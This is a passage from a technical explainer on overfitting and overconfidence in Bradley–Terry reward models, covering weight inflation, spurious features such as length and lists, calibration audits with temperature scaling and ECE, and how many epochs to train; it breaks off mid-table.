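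A prediction that should be 70% becomes 78% after inflation by 1.499, and one that should be 90% becomes 96%. But this understates the total error, because the fitted weights also scatter widely around the inflated line. Features with no true effect receive weights with a standard deviation of 4.74, where the textbook formula gives 2.66. For comparison, Sur and Candès drew the true weights in their main example from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 4. (The numbers look large because the features are small. A weight of 10 changes the log-odds by only 0.16 when its feature changes by one standard deviation.)

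Their formulas separate two sources of error in the predictions, uniform inflation of the weights and scatter in them. The true log-odds in the example have a standard deviation of 2.2 across cases. Inflation alone would raise this to 3.4, and the scatter brings it to 4.0. Dividing every weight by 1.499 would correct the inflation but leave the scatter. The scatter also makes the fitted model put the less likely outcome above 50% on about 18% of new cases, and rescaling can't change that.

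The theory has the right form for paired comparisons. When a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, with no constant term. Sur and Candès also omit the constant term. The signal strength in their example is realistic too. If people's choices followed the log-odds in that example, two independent annotators would agree about 72% of the time, close to the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues measured.

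The linear layer in the earlier example has 4,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, so the theory predicts weights that are too large by a factor well under 1.17. With only 20,000 comparisons, the ratio of features to comparisons would be 0.2, as in the main example, and the theory would predict weights roughly 1.5 times too large.

These figures rest on assumptions that a real reward model may not meet. Sur and Candès assume that the logistic model is correct, that the features are independent and normally distributed, that a finite best fit exists, and that training reaches it. The normal distribution seems not to matter much, because they got the same factor with features that take only the values 0, 1 and 2, as in genetic data. Independence is more doubtful, because length, lists, headings and bold text tend to occur together in responses. The theory also doesn't cover training the whole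 network, where the features themselves change during training.

### Weak features

In Sur and Candès's theory, every feature's weight is inflated by the same factor, and the rest of the error is random. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) report a more selective error that affects partly predictive features, which they call weak.

Leino and colleagues generated data with two equally common classes. Two strong features, one pointing to each class, had a variance of 1. Many weak features, all pointing to the same class, had a higher variance. The class means differed by 1 on every feature, so a weak feature carried the same average signal as a strong one but with more noise. They fixed the weak features' variance at 10 in one set of runs and their number at 256 in another. They trained logistic classifiers by stochastic gradient descent on 100, 500 or 1,000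 examples and averaged the results over 100 runs.

The best possible classifier for these data weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance, so a strong feature should get a weight of 1 and a weak feature with variance 10 should get 0.1. The trained classifiers gave weak features more weight than this. The excess was larger when the weak features were noisier, and it shrank as the training set grew.

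Part of the reason is probably the way gradient descent begins. Starting from zero weights, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the class means. That difference is 1 for every feature here, so strong and weak features get equal weight at first, although the strong ones should get ten times as much. Only later steps adjust for the noise. If each feature were first divided by its standard deviation, the first step would set the weights in the right proportions. Earlier training sets the scale of a neural network's internal features, so features with a large scale could similarly get too much weight early in a reward model's training.

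This account seems to conflict with the earlier finding that weights grow too large when training runs too long, because Leino and colleagues describe an excess that gradient descent removes as it converges. Both can be true if the effect depends on the number of labels. With plenty of labels, a finite best fit exists near the population weights, and an early excess fades as training approaches it. With few labels, there may be no finite best fit. In the runs with 256 weak features and 100 or 500 examples, the number of features was more than half the number of examples, so the data were almost certainly separable and the size of the weights depended on when training stopped. The experiment varied the amount of data and not the length of training, so it can't show how the excess changes over repeated epochs. More data can also mean more gradient steps, so either could have caused the excess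 to shrink.

The optimiser and the loss also matter. Leino and colleagues found that classifiers chose the class favoured by the weak features too often, and compared this error across training methods. In logistic regression, the error was weaker and appeared in fewer settings with L-BFGS, which uses information about the curvature of the loss, than with stochastic gradient descent. A support vector machine trained by a different algorithm showed little of the error.

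That error in the predictions doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary. Swapping the responses reverses every feature difference, so a Bradley–Terry model can't favour one side in general. The exaggerated weights could carry over, though, and they would add up in the same way. Length, headings, bold text and lists are each weak predictors of the winner, and they usually favour the same response. If ten such features should each have a weight of 0.1 but get 0.2, a response with all ten gains an extra point of margin over a response with none. If the margin would otherwise be zero, that extra point raises the response's predicted chance of winning from 50% to 73%.

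Some evidence suggests that deep networks have this problem in their final layer. Leino and colleagues trained an image classifier to predict whether a labeler had called the person in a photograph attractive. The classifier predicted "attractive" 7.7 percentage points too often. When they set the weights of all but the most influential final-layer features to zero, the excess fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. At least in that network, then, the low-influence features added more bias than useful prediction. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the synthetic experiment on a reward model for text.

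Low accuracy is a poor guide to whether weights are distorted. In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) trained random forests on synthetic data in which 20 features had known importances, then made the forests worse by removing either training examples or features. They scored the forests by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Forests trained on only 10 examples scored 0.68 and ranked the features by importance in a badly scrambled order, while forests with only 10 features scored lower, at 0.62, but kept those features in the correct order. Results on six medical datasets were mixed, with only two statistically significant differences, in opposite directions.

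Random forests are very different from reward models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, reward models often have modest accuracy because people disagree, and disagreement alone doesn't distort a weight if there are enough labels to average over.

### Weights that more labels would not remove

An audit may find a large weight on length or lists that overfitting did not cause. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that features irrelevant to quality can receive weight even with unlimited data. They divide a response's features into causal ones, which determine how useful it is, and spurious ones, which predict people's choices in the training data without affecting usefulness.

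They analyse DPO with a language model whose log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features. In that setting the DPO loss is a logistic regression on feature differences, so the analysis also describes a Bradley–Terry reward model with a linear score. To get a formula they assume that margins are small, which lets them replace the logistic function with a straight line. For each comparison, subtract the loser's features from the winner's. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average of these differences, and let $\Sigma$ be the table of average products of each difference with every other. The best weights with unlimited data satisfy

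$$\Sigma \mathbf{w} = 2\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

We can check the approximation with the list example, where the feature difference is $+1$ when the list wins and $-1$ when it loses. At a 60% win rate, the difference averages 0.2 and its square averages 1, so the approximate weight is $2 \times 0.2 / 1 = 0.40$, close to the exact value of 0.405.

Moya and colleagues identify two ways for a spurious feature to get weight. Under mean bias, the feature appears more often in winners than in losers, so it predicts the winner directly. Under correlation leakage, the feature is correlated with a causal one, so training gives it some of the weight that belongs to quality, even if it appears equally often in winners and losers. Their Theorem 4.1 states that if either condition holds, the spurious weight is generically nonzero, meaning it is zero only when the terms happen to cancel.

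The cancellation matters more than the word "generically" suggests, because it happens whenever people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model using quality alone and the reward model can measure quality. Suppose the better response wins 70% of the time regardless of style, and each pair contains one formal response, which is the better one in 65% of pairs. The formal response then wins $0.65 \times 0.7 + 0.35 \times 0.3 = 56\%$ of comparisons. Both mean bias and correlation are present, but the correct weight for formality is zero, and a reward model trained on unlimited labels would learn that weight.

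The weight changes if either the reward model or the dataset changes:

| Situation | Weight of formality with unlimited labels |
|---|---|
| The reward model can measure quality | 0 |
| The reward model can't measure quality | +0.24 |
| The reward model can measure quality, but the developer discards comparisons until formal responses win exactly half | −0.24 |

In the second row, quality is not measured, so formality stands in for it and its weight is the log-odds of its raw 56% win rate. A real reward model measures quality imperfectly, so its weight on formality would lie between 0 and 0.24. A positive weight would also be justified if people simply liked formality. Moya and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that changing only spurious features never changes a preference, but the evidence on tastes for length and formatting suggests that it is common. They point out that their theorem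 does not assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and uses only the averages in $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $\Sigma$. That is correct, but it matters to an auditor what caused the averages that produce a nonzero weight.

The third row shows that balancing a dataset can remove mean bias but still leave leakage. Formal responses now win and lose equally often, but they are still usually the better ones. Their 50% win rate is therefore lower than their quality predicts, so the model learns to penalise formal style. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which adds synthetic pairs to cancel a style's mean bias, acknowledges that this does not remove the leakage.

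Singhal and colleagues may have observed this effect. They discarded comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length, then retrained their reward models. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on the StackExchange data. Leakage would produce slightly negative correlations if longer answers are on average a little better. The evidence is weak, though, because the retrained WebGPT model was only 52.6% accurate, and on a third dataset, of machine-generated dialogue preferences, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

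Moya and colleagues tested their account on synthetic data in which they controlled which features mattered. In one experiment, a language model chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined how good a hotel was, while building age, lobby size and three other attributes only correlated with quality in the training data. After DPO training, the model was 92% accurate on new comparisons of the same kind. Its accuracy was 74% when the irrelevant attributes no longer predicted quality and 64% when they predicted it in reverse. In another experiment, a small neural network's accuracy under reversed correlations stayed at about 25% no matter how many training comparisons they added.

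The plateau is the clearest difference from overfitting. The excess weights described by Sur and Candès and by Leino and colleagues shrink as labels accumulate. Mean bias and leakage are properties of the data source, as *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) emphasises, so more labels from that source don't change the weight. Mean bias and leakage set the population weight, and fitting inflates it. A formality weight of 0.72 in the second row of the table would be an unwanted 0.24 multiplied by an inflation factor of 3. Longer or shorter training can change the factor, but removing the 0.24 requires a better measure of quality or different data, such as the pairs of equally good responses with random labels that Moya and colleagues add to the training set.

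The distinction is exact only when the model has reached the best fit. Before then, the model can give weight to a feature that only correlates with quality, and further training would remove that weight.

### What studies of reward models have measured

No published study appears to have measured the feature weights of a language reward model after each epoch and compared them with population weights. The argument that repeated epochs exaggerate weights, such as the weight on lists, therefore rests on the mathematics of the loss, simulations, and studies of other kinds of classifiers.

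Singhal and colleagues came closest by training reward models for several epochs and recording the preferred response's margin in each training comparison at every epoch after the first. They then averaged each comparison's margin over those epochs, grouped comparisons with similar averages, and counted how often the longer response was preferred in each group.

Most average margins were close to zero, so the models had learned little about most comparisons. The longer response had usually won the comparisons with large positive margins and lost those with large negative margins, where the model confidently contradicted the label. The models' strongest predictions therefore usually favored the longer response, whether they were right or wrong. But people had preferred the longer response in only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, which supports a weight of 0.23 for being longer.

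This pattern may reflect an exaggerated weight on length, but averaging over epochs hides whether the margins were growing. It could also arise without inflation. If length is one of the few things a reward model can learn from noisy labels, the model's largest margins will follow length even when every weight is correct. The strong correlations between length and score are also ambiguous, since multiplying all the scores by ten would not change them.

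A different experiment in the same study gives better evidence that the models relied on length more than the labels required. Singhal and colleagues added artificial comparisons in which a response written for the prompt beat a response written for a different prompt. With these in the training data, the correlation between length and score on WebGPT fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. On the StackExchange data, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.37 and accuracy rose from 70% to 72.6%. A model can apparently predict people's choices at least as well while relying much less on length, which suggests that the original reliance was not the best fit to people's choices in general. The experiment still doesn't show that extra epochs caused the excess reliance.

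*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports individual weights, including one for length, but its reward model isn't trained on preferences. The reward comes from a linear discriminator that learns to distinguish expert demonstrations from a language model's own output. When the discriminator was fitted once and then frozen, reinforcement learning increased the average response from 574 tokens to 1,480. When the discriminator was refitted during training, the average rose only from 553 to 648, even though length was still one of its features. Refitting uses new responses from the changing language model, whereas another epoch of reward model training reuses the same comparisons, so this result isn't direct evidence of what repeated epochs do to a weight.

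## How to check a trained reward model

A developer with a few thousand held-out comparisons can check a reward model's feature weights against those that people's choices support. It helps to know first how overconfident the model is overall, because dividing the scores by a constant corrects weights that are all inflated by the same factor, but not errors in their relative sizes.

### Which comparisons to hold out

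The held-out comparisons should come from prompts not used in training. When a labeler ranks nine responses to one prompt, each response appears in eight of the 36 comparisons. If a developer splits those comparisons at random, nearly every response in the test set also appears in the training set. The model may have memorised the scores of those responses, so it can look well calibrated even if it is overfitted. Comparisons from one prompt also share a labeler's quirks, so error bars should come from resampling whole prompts.

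One label per comparison is enough for most of the checks, as long as it records one person's choice, because majority votes overstate agreement. If 70% of people prefer a response, a majority of three people will prefer it 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. A reward model that matched the three-person majorities would have a margin of 1.29, when the margin that matches individual choices is 0.85. A test that used the same kind of majority vote would not reveal this error.

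Some of the comparisons should still have labels from several people, because these show how well any model could do. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, and *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that it usually stays above zero even with perfect calibration. The lowest possible score for a pairwise model is half the rate at which two people disagree. If two people agree 73% of the time, the minimum is 0.135, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. Without knowing the minimum, a developer can't tell whether a score of 0.20 comes from a poor model or from divided opinion.

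### Predicted and observed win rates

The next step is to group the comparisons by predicted probability and calculate the win rate in each group. A reliability plot has the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed win rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it for predictions above 50%.

Preference data are usually stored with the winner first, which makes it easy to check calibration incorrectly. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) warns against using the model's probability for the winning response. That response wins every time by definition, so only a model that gives every winner a probability of 100% looks calibrated. The developer should instead take the response that the model scores higher and count how often people chose it.

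The table shows what this might look like for a model whose margins are all 2.6 times too large, with 200 comparisons in each group.

| Average predicted probability | Observed win rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 6 |
| 70% | 58% | 12 |
| 80% | 63% | 17 |
| 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 99% | 85% | 14 |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of comparisons in each group. Here it is about 14 percentage points. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used ECE to show that large image classifiers were much worse calibrated than older, smaller ones. Guo and colleagues note that a reliability plot doesn't show how many cases each group contains, so a developer should print the counts beside it.

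On a finite test set, ECE is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated reward model. Suppose such a model's predictions are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and a developer sorts them into ten groups. Chance alone would give an ECE of about 4 points with 500 comparisons and about 1.4 with 5,000. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, estimates this chance ECE by drawing new labels at random from the model's own predicted probabilities 200 times and averaging the resulting ECEs. Dividing the measured ECE by that average gives a ratio that is about 1 for a calibrated model, though it can reach about 1.5 by chance.

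A reward model can also have a low ECE when its probabilities are uninformative. If it picks the winner 70% of the time and predicts 70% for every comparison, its ECE is zero, but its predictions don't indicate which pairs people disagree about. The Brier score and the log loss (the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out comparisons) penalise this. However, both combine calibration with the ability to tell winners from losers, as *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) notes, so it's worth reporting one of them alongside ECE.

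### One temperature for all margins

The temperature $T$ is the single number that minimises the held-out log loss when it divides every margin:

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\left(\frac{m_i}{T}\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the winner's margin in comparison $i$. If $T$ is above 1, the model is overconfident, and if it is below 1, the model is underconfident. When pairs predicted at 90% win 70% of the time, the model's margin is 2.20 and the labels support 0.85, so $T$ is about 2.6. Every row of the table gives roughly the same answer, which suggests that one temperature is enough. If the rows disagreed, no single $T$ would put all the points on the diagonal.

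Fitting $T$ is the same as a logistic regression of the labels on the model's margin, with no constant term. The coefficient is $1/T$, so statistics software will also give its standard error. If the predicted win rate is 90% for each of 500 comparisons, but the higher-scoring response wins only 70% of them, the 95% interval for $T$ runs from about 2.1 to 3.3. Guo and colleagues present temperature scaling as a simpler version of Platt scaling, which fits a constant as well as a slope. For pairs of responses, the constant should normally be zero, because otherwise two responses with equal scores would not get 50% each.

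*TypedBench* fits $T$ on one half of its items and evaluates it on the other half, and a developer should do the same. The developer should also report values of $T$ below 1. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which covers language models trained to answer choice, yes/no and scoring questions, found many temperatures below 1 for its trained Qwen models. It set these to 1 so that calibration could never make a prediction more confident. This is cautious for deployment, but in an audit it would hide underconfidence.

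Temperatures can be far above 1. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and found temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Dividing by a single temperature reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left the order of the items unchanged, so it couldn't improve the choice of which cases to send to a human.

$T$ will be wrong if it is fitted to the wrong kind of label. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) used small classifiers and fitted one temperature to hard labels and another to the spread of many people's answers. For language models judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human judgments per example, the temperature that best matched the spread was 2.2 to 3.5 times the hard-label temperature. For image models, with about 51 human judgments per image, it was about 1.3 times.

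The language figure probably overstates the effect of the labels, because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different examples with different losses, and the dataset with 100 judgments consists of unusually ambiguous cases. Still, the effect is in the direction expected from the arithmetic of majority votes, and Dogah's advice to collect repeated labels for the calibration set applies equally to reward models.

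Fitting a single temperature can also average out differences between groups. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) proposes a Bradley–Terry model with a separate temperature for each group of annotators' values. A developer can at least fit $T$ separately for each type of prompt, to catch inflation that affects, for example, coding questions but not medical ones.

### Why accuracy can rise while log loss worsens

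Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while log loss also depends on the size of the margin. Further training can move a few comparisons from narrowly wrong to narrowly right while making the model much more confident about those it still gets wrong. The table shows this for a reward model that gives every held-out pair a margin of the same size.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Margin | Best $T$ | Log loss | Log loss after dividing by $T$ |
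|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 72% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

By the third checkpoint, the model picks more winners than before, but its log loss is slightly worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%. A developer would see steady improvement from accuracy alone, but would conclude from log loss alone that the model had learned nothing useful.

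Guo and colleagues tracked test error and log loss while training a 110-layer image classifier. Both fell sharply when the learning rate dropped at epoch 250. The log loss then rose for the rest of the run, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They conclude that overfitting can worsen such a network's probabilities without worsening its classifications.

Both curves are therefore worth plotting at every checkpoint, along with the log loss after refitting $T$. If the raw log loss rises while the rescaled log loss falls, as in the table, the model is still learning to tell winners from losers, and the only problem is that its scores are too large. If the rescaled log loss rises too, scale is not the only problem. The model may be putting large margins on the wrong pairs or giving some features too much weight relative to others.

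### Comparing feature weights

Relative distortion is visible only in the feature weights. To estimate these, the developer subtracts one response's features from the other's in each held-out comparison. A logistic regression of the human choices on these differences gives the weights that the labels support, and a linear regression of the model's margins on the same differences gives the model's weights. Neither regression needs a constant term. Dividing the model's weights by $T$ puts the two sets on the same scale.

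Suppose $T$ is 2.6, as in the earlier example, and the regressions include everything that sways people's choices.

| Feature | Weight in the labels | Weight in the model | Model's weight divided by $T$ | Ratio to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.20 | 2.50 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Clear explanation | 1.00 | 2.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| List | 0.405 | 1.50 | 0.58 | 1.43 |
| Headings | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 2.1 |

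The full inflation factor for lists is 3.7, a uniform factor of 2.6 times a relative distortion of 1.43. After rescaling, the model predicts that lists win 64% of otherwise equal comparisons instead of 60%. The ratios for correctness and clarity are below 1 because $T$ is an average over the whole test set, so some weights end up too small when others are too large. Headings have the largest ratio but matter less than lists, because their error is under three percentage points on an otherwise equal comparison.

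Detecting a distortion of this size takes many human labels. For the gap between 0.58 and 0.405 to be two standard errors wide, you need about 540 comparisons between a response with a list and one without, assuming the other features add no uncertainty. The model's margins take very little compute, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

### False alarms

A perfectly calibrated model can fail this test if the regressions leave out features that affect people's choices. Suppose a calibrated model has a list weight of 0.57, and qualities missing from the regressions shift the log-odds of each comparison with a standard deviation of 1.5. A list then affects the win probability substantially when the two responses are otherwise similar, but hardly at all when one is plainly better. Across all comparisons, the response with the list wins only 60% of the time, so the label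 regression gives a weight of 0.405. The margins are already log-odds, so the linear regression still gives 0.57. The ratio is 1.4 even though the model is calibrated, so omitted features could explain all of the distortion of the list weight in the table.

The remedy is to estimate both sets of weights with logistic regression. The developer divides each margin by $T$, converts the result to a probability, and uses that probability as a soft label. Averaging over the qualities missing from the regression then shrinks both sets of weights equally.

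That doesn't help if the missing feature tends to appear with lists and the model exaggerates its weight. Suppose the model has the right weight for lists but gives bold text a weight of 0.6 when the labels support 0.2, and responses with lists average half a unit more bold text. If the regressions omit bold text, the estimated list weight is about 0.71 for the model and 0.51 for the labels. The model then appears to weight lists 1.4 times too heavily, although it exaggerates only the weight of bold text.

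Adding every feature that might matter creates a different problem. If length and lists have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. By chance, one weight may look too high and the other too low even when their sum is accurate, so the developer can report the combined weight. Rewriting responses to add only a list, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with a language model, avoids both problems if the rewriting leaves everything else unchanged. The developer would then compare the reward model's margin with the rate at which people choose the version with the list.

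Repeated labels can mislead when there are only a few per comparison. If 70% of people prefer one response in every pair and four people judge each pair, 26% of the pairs will split two against two. A model that correctly predicts 70% looks overconfident on those pairs and underconfident on the 25% where all four people agree. Grouping comparisons by the model's prediction instead of by the observed vote avoids this.

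Finally, the test comparisons may differ from the training comparisons. Guo and colleagues assume that the data for training, fitting $T$ and testing all come from one distribution. If the test pairs are more evenly matched than the training pairs, or come from labelers with different preferences, $T$ can exceed 1 even for a model that fits its training source perfectly. The developer should run the checks on held-out prompts from the training source first, then on new data. Problems that appear only on the new data point to a distribution shift rather than overfitting.

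### Published measurements and their limits

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of every Bradley–Terry reward model on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. They excluded two models trained by another method, whose scores can't be interpreted the same way. Each test item has a prompt and four responses, one of them correct. They used the four scores to compute the probability that each response is the best. To get the expected calibration error (ECE), they pooled these probabilities across all four positions and sorted them into ten bins of equal width.

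Thies and colleagues found that the ten models with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) also tended to be accurate. Across models, calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with accuracy, and most strongly with the overall leaderboard score. Among the benchmark's categories, the correlation was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a response addresses the question, and weakest for Math and for precise instruction following. They suggest that correctness is more a matter of degree in Safety and Focus, whereas a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

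Part of the correlation between accuracy and calibration may come from how calibration error is calculated. Suppose two models both assign 95% probability to the responses they score higher, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 5 and 25 points respectively, so the more accurate model is better calibrated even though it is no better at identifying which items are hard.

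The pooled ECE is also smaller than one that counts only the favourite response. Suppose a model gives its favourite 97% and the other three responses 1% each, but the favourite is right only 80% of the time. The gap between probability and accuracy is 17 points for the favourite and 5.7 for each of the others, so the pooled ECE is 8.5 points. Anyone repeating the measurement should also check how scores are converted to probabilities. The formula printed in the appendix divides each score by the sum of the four scores, but Bradley–Terry scores have to be exponentiated first. With scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the printed formula gives the best response 50%, while the exponential version gives 71%. Adding ten to every score should leave these probabilities unchanged, as it does with the exponential version, but the printed formula's result drops to 28%.

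A benchmark can show whether a reward model is overconfident when it makes mistakes, but not whether its probabilities match how often people prefer each response, because each item has only one right answer. A model could be right on 95% of the items, predict 95% on all of them, and also predict 95% on pairs that split people 60 to 40. It would be calibrated on the benchmark but badly overconfident about human choices. Thies and colleagues left out the benchmark's Ties category, where several responses are correct, because their test needs a single best response. That category comes closest to testing whether a model keeps its margins small when responses are equally good.

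A reward model that is calibrated about the best of four responses may not be calibrated on pairs. Thies and colleagues prove that, in general, a model can be calibrated about which items rank highest but not about the order of smaller subsets, or the reverse. They recommend testing pairs before longer rankings, and give an expected calibration error above 0.1 as an example of a high value.

*WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on feedback from real conversations and reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, a public reward model. Both figures were measured after Platt scaling, which would have removed most of any uniform inflation, so they compare the error left after rescaling, not the overconfidence of the raw scores. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that adding noise to the labels in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, lowered the calibration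 error on examples from the original RewardBench. Label noise shrinks the margins, so it can lower an overconfident model's ECE even though it makes the training data worse.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward functions whose combined prediction for each pair of responses should match the share of annotators who chose each one. Testing a single reward model against such shares requires comparisons that several people have judged separately, with every vote kept.

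## How long to train

The simplest way to keep a reward model's margins from growing larger than the evidence supports is to stop training earlier. In early stopping, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, computes each one's log loss on held-out comparisons, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Log loss suits this purpose because it depends on both how well a checkpoint orders responses and how large its margins are.

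### Log loss, accuracy or a benchmark

Many developers instead use accuracy to decide when to stop training. Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model until its held-out accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. But in the five-epoch runs they used to study training dynamics, accuracy had not fallen significantly by the end. Judging by accuracy alone, they had little reason to prefer the second epoch to the fifth, although margins can grow a great deal in between. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reports training for 30 epochs on 2,835 examples and also choosing the checkpoint with the best pairwise accuracy.

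Detecting overconfidence with log loss takes fewer labels than detecting a small change in accuracy. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair, and further training raises the model's margin from 0.85 to 1.5. The expected log loss rises by 0.04, and about 220 held-out comparisons would put that rise two standard errors above zero. Accuracy doesn't change. If the extra training also reverses the model's order on 10% of pairs, for a net gain of one percentage point in accuracy, a developer needs about 4,000 comparisons to detect the gain.

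A public benchmark is an even worse guide to the size of the margins, because its items usually have a correct answer and the benchmark counts how often the model scores that answer highest. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends evaluating a reward model by held-out accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour. Of these, only calibration directly shows whether margins have grown too large.

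Stopping training based on raw log loss can end it too soon if the only fault is that all the margins are too large by the same factor. In the earlier example with three checkpoints, the first has the lowest raw log loss, but the third has the lowest log loss after temperature scaling and is more accurate. A developer who is willing to divide the scores by $T$ can choose the third checkpoint and keep the extra accuracy.

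The comparisons used to choose a checkpoint can't also give an unbiased estimate of its loss. Zhu and colleagues chose checkpoints by the smallest loss on a validation set and reported results on a separate test set. Saving several checkpoints within each epoch also helps, since overfitting can begin before the first epoch ends. If the learning rate decays to zero over the run, though, a checkpoint from halfway through a two-epoch run differs from the final checkpoint of a one-epoch run, because the developer saved it while the learning rate was still high.

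### Where the one-epoch rule comes from

The advice to train reward models for one epoch comes in large part from Ouyang and colleagues' *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their reward model dataset had about 33,000 training prompts, and the ranking for each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* at first shuffled all the comparisons together and treated each one as a separate training example, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine responses to a prompt, each response takes part in eight comparisons, so the model can receive eight updates on the same text within one epoch. Each update starts from weights already adjusted to that text by the previous ones, which makes it easy for the model to memorise which responses won.

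The 36 comparisons also hold less information than 36 independent ones would, because they all come from one ranking. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, the label for A against C adds nothing. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries about as much information as 18 independent yes-or-no answers.

Ouyang and colleagues fixed the problem by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch. They scored each response once, computed every margin from those scores, averaged the losses and made a single update. This required much less computation, and the reward model no longer overfitted in one pass. Its accuracy and log loss on validation data both improved.

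The fix probably changed more than the number of updates per response. In the shuffled data, a prompt with nine responses counts six times as much as a prompt with four, because it has 36 comparisons instead of 6. Averaging within each prompt gives every prompt equal weight. Some of the improvement may have come from this equal weighting, or from taking fewer updates in total.

Still, the result shows that the number of epochs alone is a poor guide to the risk of overfitting. With the shuffled nine-response data, each response was involved in eight updates in a single epoch. A model that sees each response in only one comparison would need eight epochs to reach that number. Merging datasets that share responses can also increase the number of updates per response in each epoch. A developer should therefore count how many separate updates involve each response.

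Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised language models, which learned from human-written demonstrations, for 16 epochs, even though these models began to overfit on validation loss after one. The extra training improved both reward model scores and human ratings. People rated the text those models wrote, so badly calibrated probabilities did no harm as long as the text was good. Calibration matters more for a reward model because the number it outputs is what gets used.

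### How long developers train now

Training recipes from 2025 vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, used one epoch and batches of 256 comparisons in its early experiments. Its final runs used 26 million comparisons in batches of 10,240, so one pass takes about 2,500 steps. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models with up to 72 billion parameters, reports main runs of 1,536 steps with batches of about 10,000, or roughly 15 million comparisons.

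In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained much smaller reward models for five epochs. They simulated four rounds of feedback with 1,000 prompts each, using a larger reward model in place of human labelers. In their most successful variant, they trained each round's reward model on all the comparisons so far. Each model started from the same initial checkpoint, so the early comparisons didn't accumulate extra epochs.

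| Source | Training data | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 1,000 prompts per round | 5 epochs |
| *Fine-Grained Human Feedback* | 2,835 examples | 30 epochs |
| Singhal and colleagues | 18,000 to 100,000 comparisons | Usually 1–2 epochs |
| *WorldPM* | Batches of about 10,000 comparisons | 1,536 steps |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 26 million comparisons in the final runs | 1 epoch in early experiments |

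The runs with many epochs have small datasets. In their first round, Wolf and colleagues trained for five epochs on a total of about 5,000 comparisons, counting repeats, which is a tiny fraction of the number in the WorldPM run. With millions of comparisons, a model can also learn most of what a benchmark measures long before an epoch ends. After training on 290,000 comparisons, or 1.8% of its training set, an early version of the largest Skywork model had a higher average benchmark score than the previous best open reward model.

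Even with more data, margins need to be checked against people's choices, because most of the Skywork labels no longer record one person's choice. In the second stage of preparing the data, which used no human annotators, the developers kept labels that agreed with their current best reward model and had language models settle the rest. Suppose 60% of people prefer a list and the reward model always favours lists. The labels favouring the list are kept without review, while the other 40% go to a language model, which may reverse them. Held-out comparisons that have gone through the same process will support a margin well above 0.405, the margin that matches a 60% preference, so early stopping based on them will come too late for a model of human choices.

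### Gains from a second epoch

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the one-epoch rule directly. They trained 120 Bradley–Terry reward models and compared one, two and three epochs in five configurations. The base models were Tulu, from the Allen Institute for AI, with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen, with 7 billion. The Tulu dataset has 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork dataset has 80,000 from existing collections. The table gives the average score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

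| Base model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
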